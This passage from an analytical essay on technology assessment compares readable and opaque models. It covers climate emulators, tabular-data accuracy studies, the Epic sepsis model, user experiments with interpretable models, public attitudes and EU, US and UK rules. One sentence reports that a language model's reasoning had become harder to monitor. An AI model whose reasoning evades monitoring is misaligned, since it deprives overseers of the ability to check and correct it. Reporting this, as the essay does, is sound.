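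Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature have also risen together, so past data cannot show how much of the warming of the air to attribute to each. A simplified example shows the problem. Let $\Delta S$ be the warming of the sea surface and $\Delta C$ the rise in carbon dioxide, in units chosen so that the two have been equal in the past. Suppose the warming of the air is

$$\Delta T = a\,\Delta S + b\,\Delta C .$$

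Past data then determine only the sum $a+b$. If the sum is 1, a model with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ fits exactly as well as one with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.7$. But if the sea surface warms by 4 degrees while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first model predicts 3.6 degrees of warming in the air and the second only 1.2.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in ACE2-SHiELD, an emulator, which is a network trained to imitate the physics-based model SHiELD. The researchers gave the emulator the sea temperatures of 1980 to 2020 but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The warming sea should still have heated the air a good deal, but in the emulator the air warmed by only about 0.3 degrees, clearly less than in SHiELD under the same conditions. When the researchers made the sea surface 4 degrees warmer and left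 carbon dioxide at historical levels, the emulator predicted that the land would cool.

The same emulator had been accurate for historical years left out of its training. Testing on those years could not reveal the fault, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in them, just as they had in the training years.

Both sides of the dispute about priority could cite this case. Researchers found the fault by changing one input and watching the result, as a reliabilist would recommend, not by reading the network. But they had no observations to show that the result was wrong. They needed physical knowledge to choose which input to change and to see that a much warmer ocean should not cool the land. Testing an opaque model in unobserved conditions depends on understanding the world, though not the model's inner workings.

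### Attempts to correct the fault

Withholding carbon dioxide data prevents a model from using them to infer the date, although sea temperature can still give a weaker indication. It also creates problems. ACE2.1-ERA5, which took part in the intercomparison, underestimated recent warming, whereas an earlier version that received carbon dioxide data had reproduced it. Beucler and colleagues say that users of a climate model must at least be able to vary drivers such as greenhouse gases independently, which they cannot do if the model has no such input. Henn and colleagues hope to relax their rule against carbon dioxide inputs in a later round of the intercomparison.

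In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 of the network's 44 inputs at random at each training step, so that it could not rely too heavily on any one of them. This masking cannot supply information that the training data lack, but it reduced the underestimate of the 2015 to 2024 warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 degrees per decade. However, it made the forecasts of the total amount of water in the air worse.

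Clark and colleagues ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD, with the sea surface warming by 1 degree a year and carbon dioxide changing to a random level every 30 days. An emulator trained partly on these runs learned the effects of sea surface warming and carbon dioxide separately. In a test that was not part of its training, with the sea 4 degrees warmer, its typical error in the pattern of warming was only 0.22 degrees. It needed about a quarter less training data than either of two earlier emulators.

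A version trained without the random runs was reasonably accurate near the ground when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level, but much less accurate in its response to an ocean 4 degrees warmer. The researchers might have accepted this version if they had run only the milder test.

The real Earth has never had a decade in which carbon dioxide jumped at random, so the new data had to come from a physics-based model, SHiELD. The error of 0.22 degrees therefore measures the difference between the emulator and SHiELD, not between the emulator and the climate. If SHiELD is wrong about clouds in a warmer world, the emulator will probably be wrong in the same way. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the emulator inherits SHiELD's biases and has no inputs for several other known influences on climate. In one of the emulator's four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere changed abruptly in year 506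 and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 degrees in about eight years, which they cannot yet explain.

Beucler and colleagues point out that AI weather models also depend on physics. Developers train them on reconstructions of past weather such as ERA5, and most of their forecasts start from an estimate of current weather from a physics-based system. A government that closed its physics-based centre because AI forecasts had become better would therefore lose a source of the data those forecasts need.

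### Physics-based models are not simply comprehensible

Like other large simulations, HRES is too big for anyone to trace its calculation. Its builders can state its equations, but not all of these are laws of physics. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these comparisons as tests of an opaque model against a comprehensible one.

Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than the grid cells of a global climate model, so modelers represent them with approximate formulas and tune the uncertain parameters to observations. Beucler and colleagues call turbulence, clouds and convection a dominant source of uncertainty in climate projections. Physics-based models are therefore much more reliable in their treatment of energy conservation than in their treatment of the clouds that help determine how much the planet warms. This is a reason for caution about the tests with a warmer ocean, which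 use physics-based models as the standard.

It can be hard to see how such formulas work together, even for someone who can read each one. Beucler and colleagues describe attempts to improve ICON-A, a physics-based model of the atmosphere, with formulas that a program had found in data. The new formulas helped only when the researchers also retuned the existing ones. One likely reason is that the old formulas had been compensating for one another's errors, as the walls and windows did in the heating model. Someone who read each formula separately could easily miss this.

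The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. NeuralGCM, one of the models in the intercomparison, calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes. It captured most of the observed warming trend without carbon dioxide as an input. So did ArchesWeatherGen, which has no physical equations for the atmosphere, so a model can reproduce most of the trend without a physical core.

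The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), which builds such a hybrid, makes the choice separately for each part of its model. For snow, it uses a learned component constrained to conserve water and energy. The snow conditions of a warmer world plausibly already exist at other latitudes or lower on the same mountains, so today's data may well cover them. For the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation, it uses physical equations, because this effect is mixed with that of rising temperatures in the historical record.

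An assessor can use the same reasoning without understanding either kind of calculation. For each part of a model that affects the advice, the assessor can ask whether anyone has observed the process it represents under conditions like those expected. If so, a learned component with a good record may be the best choice. Nobody has observed clouds above an ocean 4 degrees warmer, so the assessor has to ask specialists what physical reasons support their formulas and how much the projected warming changes when they use different ones.

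## What comprehensible models cost in accuracy and what their users gain

Both kinds of weather model are too large for anyone to follow, so comparing them does not show how much accuracy an assessor loses by choosing a readable model. Comparisons on tables of data, such as loan records and patient files, give a better idea. The loss is often small when each column means something to people, but it can be large for images and text. Readability might make up for some of the loss if it helped people catch a model's mistakes, but there is little experimental evidence so far that it does.

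### Many models that fit almost equally well

A table of data rarely singles out one best model. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, and the best model in some large family wrongly predicts repayment for 20 per cent of them. Many other models in the family may be wrong on 20.3 or 20.8 per cent, and the bank would hardly notice the difference. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the collection of such nearly equal models, called the Rashomon set after a Kurosawa film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. For a family of models $F$, it is

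$$\{\, f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \,\} ,$$

where $\hat L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the smallest such error, and $\theta$ is the extra error that people are willing to accept. If the bank accepts one extra percentage point, its set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21 per cent of the loans.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. Suppose the family includes 300 readable models, each as likely as any other model to belong to the set. If 1 in 100 models in the family belongs, the chance that at least one readable model does is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95 per cent. If only one in a million belongs, the chance is 0.03 per cent. Semenova and colleagues replace the rough assumption of equal likelihood with conditions on how closely simple models can approximate complex ones, under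 which they prove that some simple model is about as accurate as the best complex one.

They also examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, allowing more complexity at first reduced the error of the best model and then hardly changed it. This is good evidence that added complexity soon stops improving accuracy much within those two families, but weaker evidence about large neural networks, which belong to neither.

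Noise in the data helps explain why so many models are nearly equal in accuracy. Suppose one model predicts that a group making up 2 per cent of a bank's applicants will repay, and another predicts that they won't. If everyone in the group repays, the second model's error rate is 2 percentage points higher. But if 55 per cent repay and 45 per cent don't, the gap is only 0.2 points, so two models can disagree about several such groups and still be almost equally accurate. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) add that practitioners change how they train models in response to noise, which also makes the nearly equal models a larger share of the family of models considered. They report that this share is often large for tabular data from criminal justice, health care and lending.

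Poor measurement has a similar effect. Patient records, for instance, reflect a patient's true state of health imperfectly. Lin and colleagues consider a case where the true state and the recorded value both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$. In the records, the straight-line part of the relation between health and outcome is then multiplied by $r$, the quadratic part by $r^2$ and the cubic part by $r^3$. With $r = 0.5$, half of the straight-line part remains but only an eighth of the cubic part, so a model that ignores the cubic part loses little accuracy. A relation with no straight-line part gets weaker but does not become straight.

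Two equally accurate models can give different results for the same person. If each is wrong about 20 per cent of applicants, their results may differ for as many as 40 per cent. A bank that switches to an equally accurate but more comprehensible model may therefore refuse loans to many people it would have accepted under the old one.

### How close readable models come

Developers of new comprehensible models report small losses in accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of earlier cases, and lets users see the weights. Across 55 data sets, the model was right 82.88 per cent of the time, within 0.2 per cent of its opaque counterpart. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted towards a prediction, but a neural network still determines how similar two patients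 are, and the weights don't explain how it does so.

The neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), also designed to be readable, beat older readable models on nearly all the datasets its developers tried. It matched opaque models on several datasets and was slightly behind two popular opaque models on one. This is encouraging for anyone building a new readable model, but it also implies that the older ones, which many courts and hospitals would recognise, did not perform as well as a readable model can.

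How much accuracy is lost therefore depends partly on which readable model a developer picks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 tables. The best at predicting numbers were additive models, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Methods that explicitly keep a model's structure sparse took much longer to train, so developers who want a readable model may need more time.

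Lin and colleagues cite independent evidence from a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies, which found that machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression. For many tabular datasets of this kind, Rudin seems to be right that people lose little accuracy by insisting on a model they can understand.

### Images, text and raw signals

Unlike a column headed "income", the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. An image model has to combine thousands of pixels into edges, shapes and objects. People recognise a dog at once, but they cannot easily write down the rules for combining the pixels. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, recall that engineers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language. The results were poor, and networks that learn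 their own features then did much better. They take this as evidence that some data contain patterns too complex for simple models.

The argument from noise is also weaker here. People agree almost perfectly on whether a clear photograph shows a dog, so a model that mislabels some unusual dogs loses accuracy that another model can gain. (X-rays are noisier, because doctors often disagree about them.)

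Crook and colleagues raise three objections to the general claim that a readable model is nearly always available. First, nobody has shown that the set of nearly equally accurate models is large in every field, or that a large set must include a simple model. Second, a decision tree that is readable with five branches becomes unreadable if it has to grow to fifty thousand to match a neural network. Third, even where a good readable model exists, developers may not find it in a reasonable time, because searching for the best decision tree is a notoriously hard computing problem.

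The objection about size seems the most serious for technology assessment, because it also applies to tables. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had over 4,000 terms, and no parliament could review them all. The objection about time matters less when the stakes are high, since a government can afford a longer search. Crook and colleagues accept this but add that a fair comparison would give the same time and money to people trying to explain the opaque model.

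Language models have no comprehensible alternatives of similar ability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Fifteen comparisons under changed conditions

Most of these results come from ordinary tests, which are weak evidence of how models perform in new conditions. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are the safer choice wherever relations in the data change over time. He gives each field up to five points, one each for unstable relations, poor transfer between institutions, scarce data, doubtful labels and weak causal knowledge. He predicts that simple models will outperform complex ones in fields with three or more points, and finds this prediction correct in thirteen of fifteen fields.

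Lukas argues in part that data go out of date. If relations in hospital records hold for about three years and a hospital adds 7,000 usable records a year, it will never have more than about 21,000 relevant ones. This is a good reason not to expect more data to make every complex model reliable. But by Lukas's own rule of thumb, a model of deaths in intensive care could need as few as 1,200 records. He replies that far more are needed when conditions change, but he gives no figure, which makes the rule hard to test.

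The thirteen successes also depend on how he picks the winners. For intensive care, he fitted a logistic regression and a neural network to the earliest period in a set of records covering 68,546 stays. The scores below are the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training data) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
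| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network scored higher in every period. Even in its worst period, it would rank 740 of 1,000 such pairs of patients correctly, compared with 716 for the logistic regression. Lukas still counts the logistic regression as the winner, because its score hardly changed while the network's fell by 0.194. In fields where he expects simple models to win, he counts a simple model as the winner if its score falls less, even if it scores lower on the new data. He picks the winner by its score on new data only in fields where he expects complex models to win.

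The size of the fall is also misleading. The network scored 0.954 on the patients it learned from, and it may have memorised some of their details, whereas a logistic regression with nine inputs can memorise very little. Some of the network's fall would therefore probably have appeared with any new patients, even if nothing at the hospital had changed. From the second period to the third, both models improved by about the same amount. The network also received every numerical measurement available, while the logistic regression received only nine that experts had chosen.

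A score with stable accuracy helps a hospital plan, because the hospital knows how well the score will perform. But the hospital could also form a realistic expectation of the network's accuracy by testing it on held-out patients, and patients gain nothing from a model that is consistently less accurate.

### Loans, and pairs from different studies

The loan data are better evidence for Lukas. He fitted several models to 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on later ones. A large neural network scored 0.720 on the training loans and 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. A logistic regression with eight inputs improved by 0.020 over the same years, and his figures imply that it reached at least 0.694. The simple model was more stable and, in the last period, slightly more accurate.

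The model is less transparent than it looks. Its inputs include the applicant's FICO score, which a company calculates with a proprietary formula, and the interest rate, which depends on the lender's own view of the risk. Anyone can see how much weight the model gives the FICO score, but not why a particular applicant's score is low.

Lukas ran one more comparison himself, on census data about income. He trained the models on data from men and tested them on data from women, and the network scored 0.88 while the logistic regression scored 0.80. In the three pairs he ran, the network's lowest score was clearly higher twice, and the logistic regression's was higher once, by 0.003.

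He took the figures for the other twelve pairs from published studies, and he does not show that the two models in each pair were tested on the same cases. If they weren't, a difference in scores may come from differences in the patients or the years rather than the models. In one pair, COMPAS ties with a two-input rule, and he counts this as a win for the simple rule. Another pair compares splitting money equally among shares with using a mathematical method to choose the split, and neither is a learned model of the kind at issue.

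Lukas's index favours simple models in ten of the fifteen fields, and he counts eight of those as successes. Judged only by the scores he lists for new data, the simple model is ahead in six of these ten fields, the complex model is ahead in three, and they tie in one. The other five fields, including board games and protein structure, mostly illustrate the index, because few people doubted that complex models do better there. Lukas calls the exercise exploratory, and its results should be treated as no more than that.

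The procedure Lukas recommends to others is better than his own scoring. He says developers should train a readable and a complex model on the same data, test both under changed conditions, and adopt the complex one only if it is better by some margin. Someone has to choose this margin. At 0.01 the hospital would adopt the network for intensive care, but at 0.05 it would keep the logistic regression. Lukas also makes the testable prediction that until 2029, opaque foundation models will often fail to beat simple clinical scores by 0.05 in trials at several hospitals.

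### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had published a thorough test. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 0.63, well below the figures Epic had given, and at the warning level the hospital used, it missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients before using it.

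Lukas compares the 0.63 for Epic's model with 0.74 for qSOFA, a bedside score with three components, and treats the difference as evidence against complex models. But Epic's model was a form of logistic regression. Hospitals could not inspect it properly because it was proprietary, not because the calculation was too complex to follow. The case is therefore evidence against relying on a supplier's figures, and it shows that a fairly simple model can also do badly at a new site. A test on local patients exposed the problem, and a reliabilist would have recommended such a test.

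### When leaving out detail helps

Limited data give simple models an advantage that does not depend on any change in conditions. The threshold of one half that Lin and colleagues derive, for the share of the curved relation that has to survive the move to new conditions, assumes that each model has learned its relation perfectly. In practice both models also contain errors from having learned from too few cases. Let $V_F$ and $V_L$ be the average squared size of these errors for the flexible and the linear model, and $\|g_S\|^2$ the average square of the curved part in the old conditions. Under some simplifying assumptions, the share of the curve that has to survive becomes

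$$\frac12 + \frac{V_F - V_L}{2\,\|g_S\|^2} .$$

Suppose $\|g_S\|^2$ is 4, $V_F$ is 3 and $V_L$ is 1. Then three quarters of the curve has to persist before the flexible model is better. If $V_F$ rises above 5, the required share exceeds 1, and the linear model does better even if nothing changes. With a very large data set, both errors shrink towards zero and the required share approaches a half.

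This supports simple models for small data sets in unstable fields, but gives no reason to prefer them where data are plentiful and relations are stable. Developers can also choose something between a straight line and a huge network. Lin and colleagues suggest adding complexity in steps, for instance a few curves and then a few interactions, and checking after each step how much of the improvement remains at other hospitals or in other years. On the intensive-care data, the network's lead over the logistic regression fell from 0.221 on the training patients to 0.024 and 0.021 in the two later periods. A hospital would have to decide whether a lead of about 0.02 justifies using a model that its doctors cannot understand.

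The strongest evidence would come from a trial in which developers finalize both models before anyone knows the outcomes in the new conditions, then wait for those outcomes. Lin and colleagues recommend such a trial but do not report one.

### Pricing apartments

A readable model might still be worth some lost accuracy if people could correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. For nearly all the apartments, including all the ordinary ones, every group saw the same prediction, so differences between groups came from how the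 researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model in the sense that they were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model's estimates were more accurate on average than their own.

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model's price for it was far too high. People who saw the formula could in principle spot the reason, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

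Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers think that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the three bathrooms. This fits their finding that people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst on several measures.

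The experiments are large, and the researchers announced their main hypotheses in advance, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less certain how far it applies to experts, because the participants were not estate agents, earned only a few dollars, and lost nothing by being wrong. The clearest evidence comes from one invented apartment, which has no true price. Any agency could also give its staff the warning that removed the problem, which was to look out for unusual cases.

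### People who build models for a living

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a data set and asked them questions about the data and the model. A control group worked with the usual programming tools. Other groups also had either a readable additive model or an opaque model with explanations from SHAP, shown as fixed charts or an interactive display. The practitioners with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive displays took more effort and did not help.

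Kaur and colleagues explain this by *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and the question is whether a much lower fare or an age of 70 would turn a predicted survivor aged 37 into a predicted victim. Both sound plausible, but for this passenger, who travelled first class, only the lower fare would change the prediction. Someone who glances at a chart showing that older people died more often may choose the age and move on. Practitioners who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more accurate answers.

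The study gives reason to be careful with charts, but it provides less evidence about readable models than its title suggests. The 17 per cent figure combines people who had a readable model with people who had explanations of an opaque one, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the readable model. The questions also tested how well people understood the data and the model, not whether they noticed that the model was wrong.

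More recent studies are small. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on the *Titanic* data. On ten questions, the novices averaged 80.9 per cent correct and the experts 74.2 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The study is more informative about how they worked. Novices went through the charts thoroughly and sometimes relied on them too much, while experts started from their own hypotheses and looked only at the charts they thought they needed. Both groups were about equally confident. The oldest participant was 30, so the study shows little about people with decades of experience. The participants also had no readable model to work with.

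*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a readable model on 25 people, ranging from novices to experts. They answered 83.2 per cent of the warm-up questions correctly, such as how a prediction would change if one input changed. This shows that people can work with such a model but, as with the two-fact formula for apartments, not that they would notice a mistake.

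### Reading a model before it goes into use

These studies mostly test people who have a few minutes with a model to work through a set of questions or predictions. The researchers on the pneumonia project, by contrast, knew the subject, checked the model's terms one by one before any hospital relied on it, and could change what looked wrong. A parliament's assessors would usually be closer to their position than to that of someone pricing apartments online. But the pneumonia case has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many faults the same researchers would have found in the same time by testing an opaque model with altered inputs.

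For people who check individual predictions, a short calculation shows how much help they would need. If a model makes $e$ errors per 100 cases and its users correct a share $c$ of them, $e(1-c)$ errors remain. Suppose an opaque model makes 8 errors and its users correct 20 per cent, which leaves 6.4. A readable model that makes 9 errors leaves fewer only if

$$9(1-c) < 6.4 ,$$

which means if its users correct more than about 29 per cent. They would also have to avoid spoiling predictions that were right, as the people pricing ordinary apartments often did. If reading the model makes no difference to how many mistakes people correct, the readable model is worse by 0.8 errors per 100 cases.

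In new conditions, both the model's errors and the share that users correct may change. Specialists may catch more mistakes because they are alert, or fewer because they don't yet know what a normal result looks like. Researchers could measure this by giving hydrologists or transport planners several days to find a fault planted in a model. Half of them could read the model and the other half could only test it, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the fault.

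## Who should decide and how an assessment can record the choice

An experiment with planted faults could measure how much being able to read a model helps hydrologists, but not how many more errors to accept so that residents have a chance to object. When the choice of model depends on this kind of judgement and nobody is assigned to make it, the people who build the model tend to make it, and they may not notice that they are doing so.

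### The candidates

Modellers know best how their models can fail. They also cannot avoid the decision entirely, because they take inductive risks whenever they choose a method or decide which data are sound, as Douglas pointed out. But they have a stake in their own models, and nobody elected them to decide whose harm matters more.

Assessors are less attached to a particular model, but many of them think they should be neutral. The US Congress demanded neutrality from its Office of Technology Assessment. *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Nierling and Torgersen, 2019) recounts that when the office aimed at better policy for the common good, people took this as a preference for the Democratic Party. The office then tried strict neutrality, which led to unrealistic reports and a loss of influence. It did better once it gave each competing interest something. European offices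 still differ on neutrality. The British parliamentary office takes no position, while the Danish Board of Technology made recommendations.

Grunwald thinks assessors have to include different positions and therefore must not favour particular solutions. Pierre Delvenne, a political scientist who also works on technology assessment, thinks they must openly commit to some positions. An assessor can hardly abstain completely from choosing between two models, since using one of them is already a choice. The assessor could run both and report both results, which works well if the results agree. If they disagree, the parliament has to choose, probably with less time and knowledge than the assessor.

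The ministry or agency that commissions the work knows how it will use the result and has to answer for the decision, which is a good reason to let it set the weights. But it may also benefit from an opaque model. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) recalls a case in which administrators received COVID-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Officials who may be blamed for a decision should not be the only ones to decide how closely others can inspect it.

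Legislators have the best claim to weigh harms to different people, because voters can remove them from office. Legislators cannot weigh the harms for every model, but they can set limits, for example by banning secret models in criminal sentencing.

The people affected bear the consequences of errors, so their views on the weights matter a great deal. But they seldom agree. In a pandemic, a patient who may need a hospital bed and a restaurant owner facing closure will weigh a false alarm differently. And some of the people a sea wall is meant to protect in 2080 cannot be consulted because they are not yet born. Consulting those affected is therefore necessary, but someone with authority must still decide.

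The most defensible arrangement seems to be for the body accountable for the decision to set the weights in public, within limits set by the legislature and after hearing from those affected. Modellers and assessors would estimate the errors and work out which weights change the choice.

### What people say when asked

Nussberger and colleagues asked 2,475 people about the explainability of AI systems in seven studies. In the first three, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it was accurate, for twenty uses ranging from parole to organising photos. The average rating was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. People cared most about an explanation when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce.

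Two further studies asked participants to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider, which ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Participants preferred accuracy overall, and slightly more so when stakes were high or goods were scarce. They were therefore more willing to give up an explanation under the same conditions that made people want one more. Both findings can hold because high stakes can make explainability more important while increasing the importance of accuracy even more.

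The preference was mild. In the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and stakes and scarcity had extremely small effects. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

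van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time. In February 2019 two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, met for five days each. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury so that together they would resemble the English population. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems to use in each. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

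| | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

One juror compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that he has won but not in which order the balls came out. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that people could use to do better next time. They also thought that the data in these fields were more likely to be biased, and some doubted that a program could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Some jurors may therefore have voted for system A because they doubted the accuracy of the other systems, rather than because they were willing to give up accuracy.

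Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country. The Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, but in the other two scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than from applicants or offenders.

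Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI. Nobody had asked the doctors to give up any accuracy for explainability, so their preference may not contradict the juries.

The main limitation of these studies for technology assessment is that the researchers told people how accurate each system was. In new conditions nobody knows this, and an explanation is also a way to find out. Neither study measured how people value explanations for that purpose. Both were also about decisions on individual cases, not advice to a government. A forecast of hospital beds is about health care, but a government may use it to close schools and restaurants, and people who object to that may want reasons as much as the jurors wanted them in criminal justice. The results do show that an assessor can't assume the public wants explanations however much accuracy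 is lost.

### What the rules require

Some laws settle this choice for one kind of decision, but most rules leave more of it open. Van der Veer and colleagues note that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan, however accurate their model is.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for comprehensibility and reliability in the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must also state how accurate it is and what foreseeable circumstances could change this, which helps anyone who wants to use it in new conditions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. A developer therefore cannot make up for failing one duty by doing well on the other. But the Act does not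 rank models that meet both, or specify how much accuracy a developer may give up to make a system easier to interpret.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. The duties will probably never apply to many of the models that assessors use, because advising a parliament on traffic or energy is not in itself a high-risk use, and a simulation whose rules people wrote themselves may not count as AI under the Act.

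The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other qualities of trustworthy AI, including interpretability, which gives reliability some priority. This makes sense as a minimum, since explaining a model's output is of little use if the model is mostly wrong. But NIST also accepts that organisations may have to trade some predictive accuracy for interpretability. It says the choice depends on the values at stake in each case and asks organisations to be open about how they decide.

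The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on analysis and models, gives separate responsibilities to the people who commission an analysis, those who do it and those who check it. It recommends more checking where more is at stake. It is more helpful on who should decide than on whether reliability or comprehensibility should come first.

The most specific ranking comes from *Opting for the technical solution*, guidance without legal force from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT. According to the guidance, accuracy may matter more than explainability in health care, explainability is much more important in policing, and the two matter about equally in recruitment. The guidance also advises developers to choose the more interpretable of two models that perform equally well. The ranking matches the jurors' votes so closely that the two may not be independent. It is a reasonable starting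 point for a hospital or a police force, but less useful to a government in a pandemic, whose decisions concern both health and the use of state power.

### Making the values visible

If the rules do not set the weights, people should at least be able to see which weights an assessment used. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (*Making the invisible visible Normativities in and of technology assessment*, 2019) argue that assessors often overlook the values in their own work. They distinguish the values *of* technology assessment, mainly the ideal that involving more people leads to better decisions, from the values *in* it, which participants and assessors bring to a particular project.

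Values can enter an assessment through the design of the project. Assessors often ask citizens about ethics but don't invite them to question how experts selected and presented the facts. In workshops with companies and other organised groups, topics such as start-ups and regulation have displaced questions about the good life. Technology developers have played down citizens' worries about whether food is natural, because such worries are hard to quantify.

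Leaving the facts to experts works particularly badly for the choice between models. For example, residents who know of an unmapped well near a planned waste site have a factual objection to the groundwater model, and an assessor who asked only about their values would not hear it.

Lucivero and colleagues recommend that assessors show how the people involved actually negotiate the terms on which they take part, instead of presuming that discussion improves decisions. They also want assessors to let everyone involved debate the rules of the discussion and the biases in it, and to acknowledge and examine the ideal of good decision-making they work with. Nierling and Torgersen report a similar proposal by Kollek, who wants assessors to give up the fiction of neutrality and stay constantly aware of the values they work under.

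This is good advice, but it is hard to check whether an institute follows it, since any institute can claim to be reflective. Lucivero and colleagues also leave open whether a report should only set out the different positions or argue for one. An assessor can still record what was chosen for a particular model, and why, without first settling either issue.

### A record of the choice

Such a record could fit on two pages and have seven entries:

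- the purpose, meaning which decision the result will serve and who will use it, much like the context of use for medical simulations
- the known differences between the conditions of use and those in which people have tested the model
- the tests made and their results, including the bad ones
- the result of a simple comparison model on the same tests
- the weight given to each kind of error and to people's ability to contest the result
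- who set these weights, and when
- what would reopen the choice

The comparison model serves as a benchmark, like the simple rule in a skill score. The weights can be ranges, because the choice is often the same throughout a range. Whoever sets them should do so before seeing what each model implies for the policy. Otherwise a minister who wants to build a road can look at both results and then give more weight to whichever quality the more favourable model has.

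### The German intensive-care forecast

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the German government wanted to know where intensive-care units might run out of beds. The Federal Institute for Population Research (BiB) built a simulation with the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS). The simulation ran every day from November 2020 to February 2023, according to HLRS's *Computational Immediate Response Center for Emergencies*. HLRS (2022) reported that the results went to the health and interior ministries each week.

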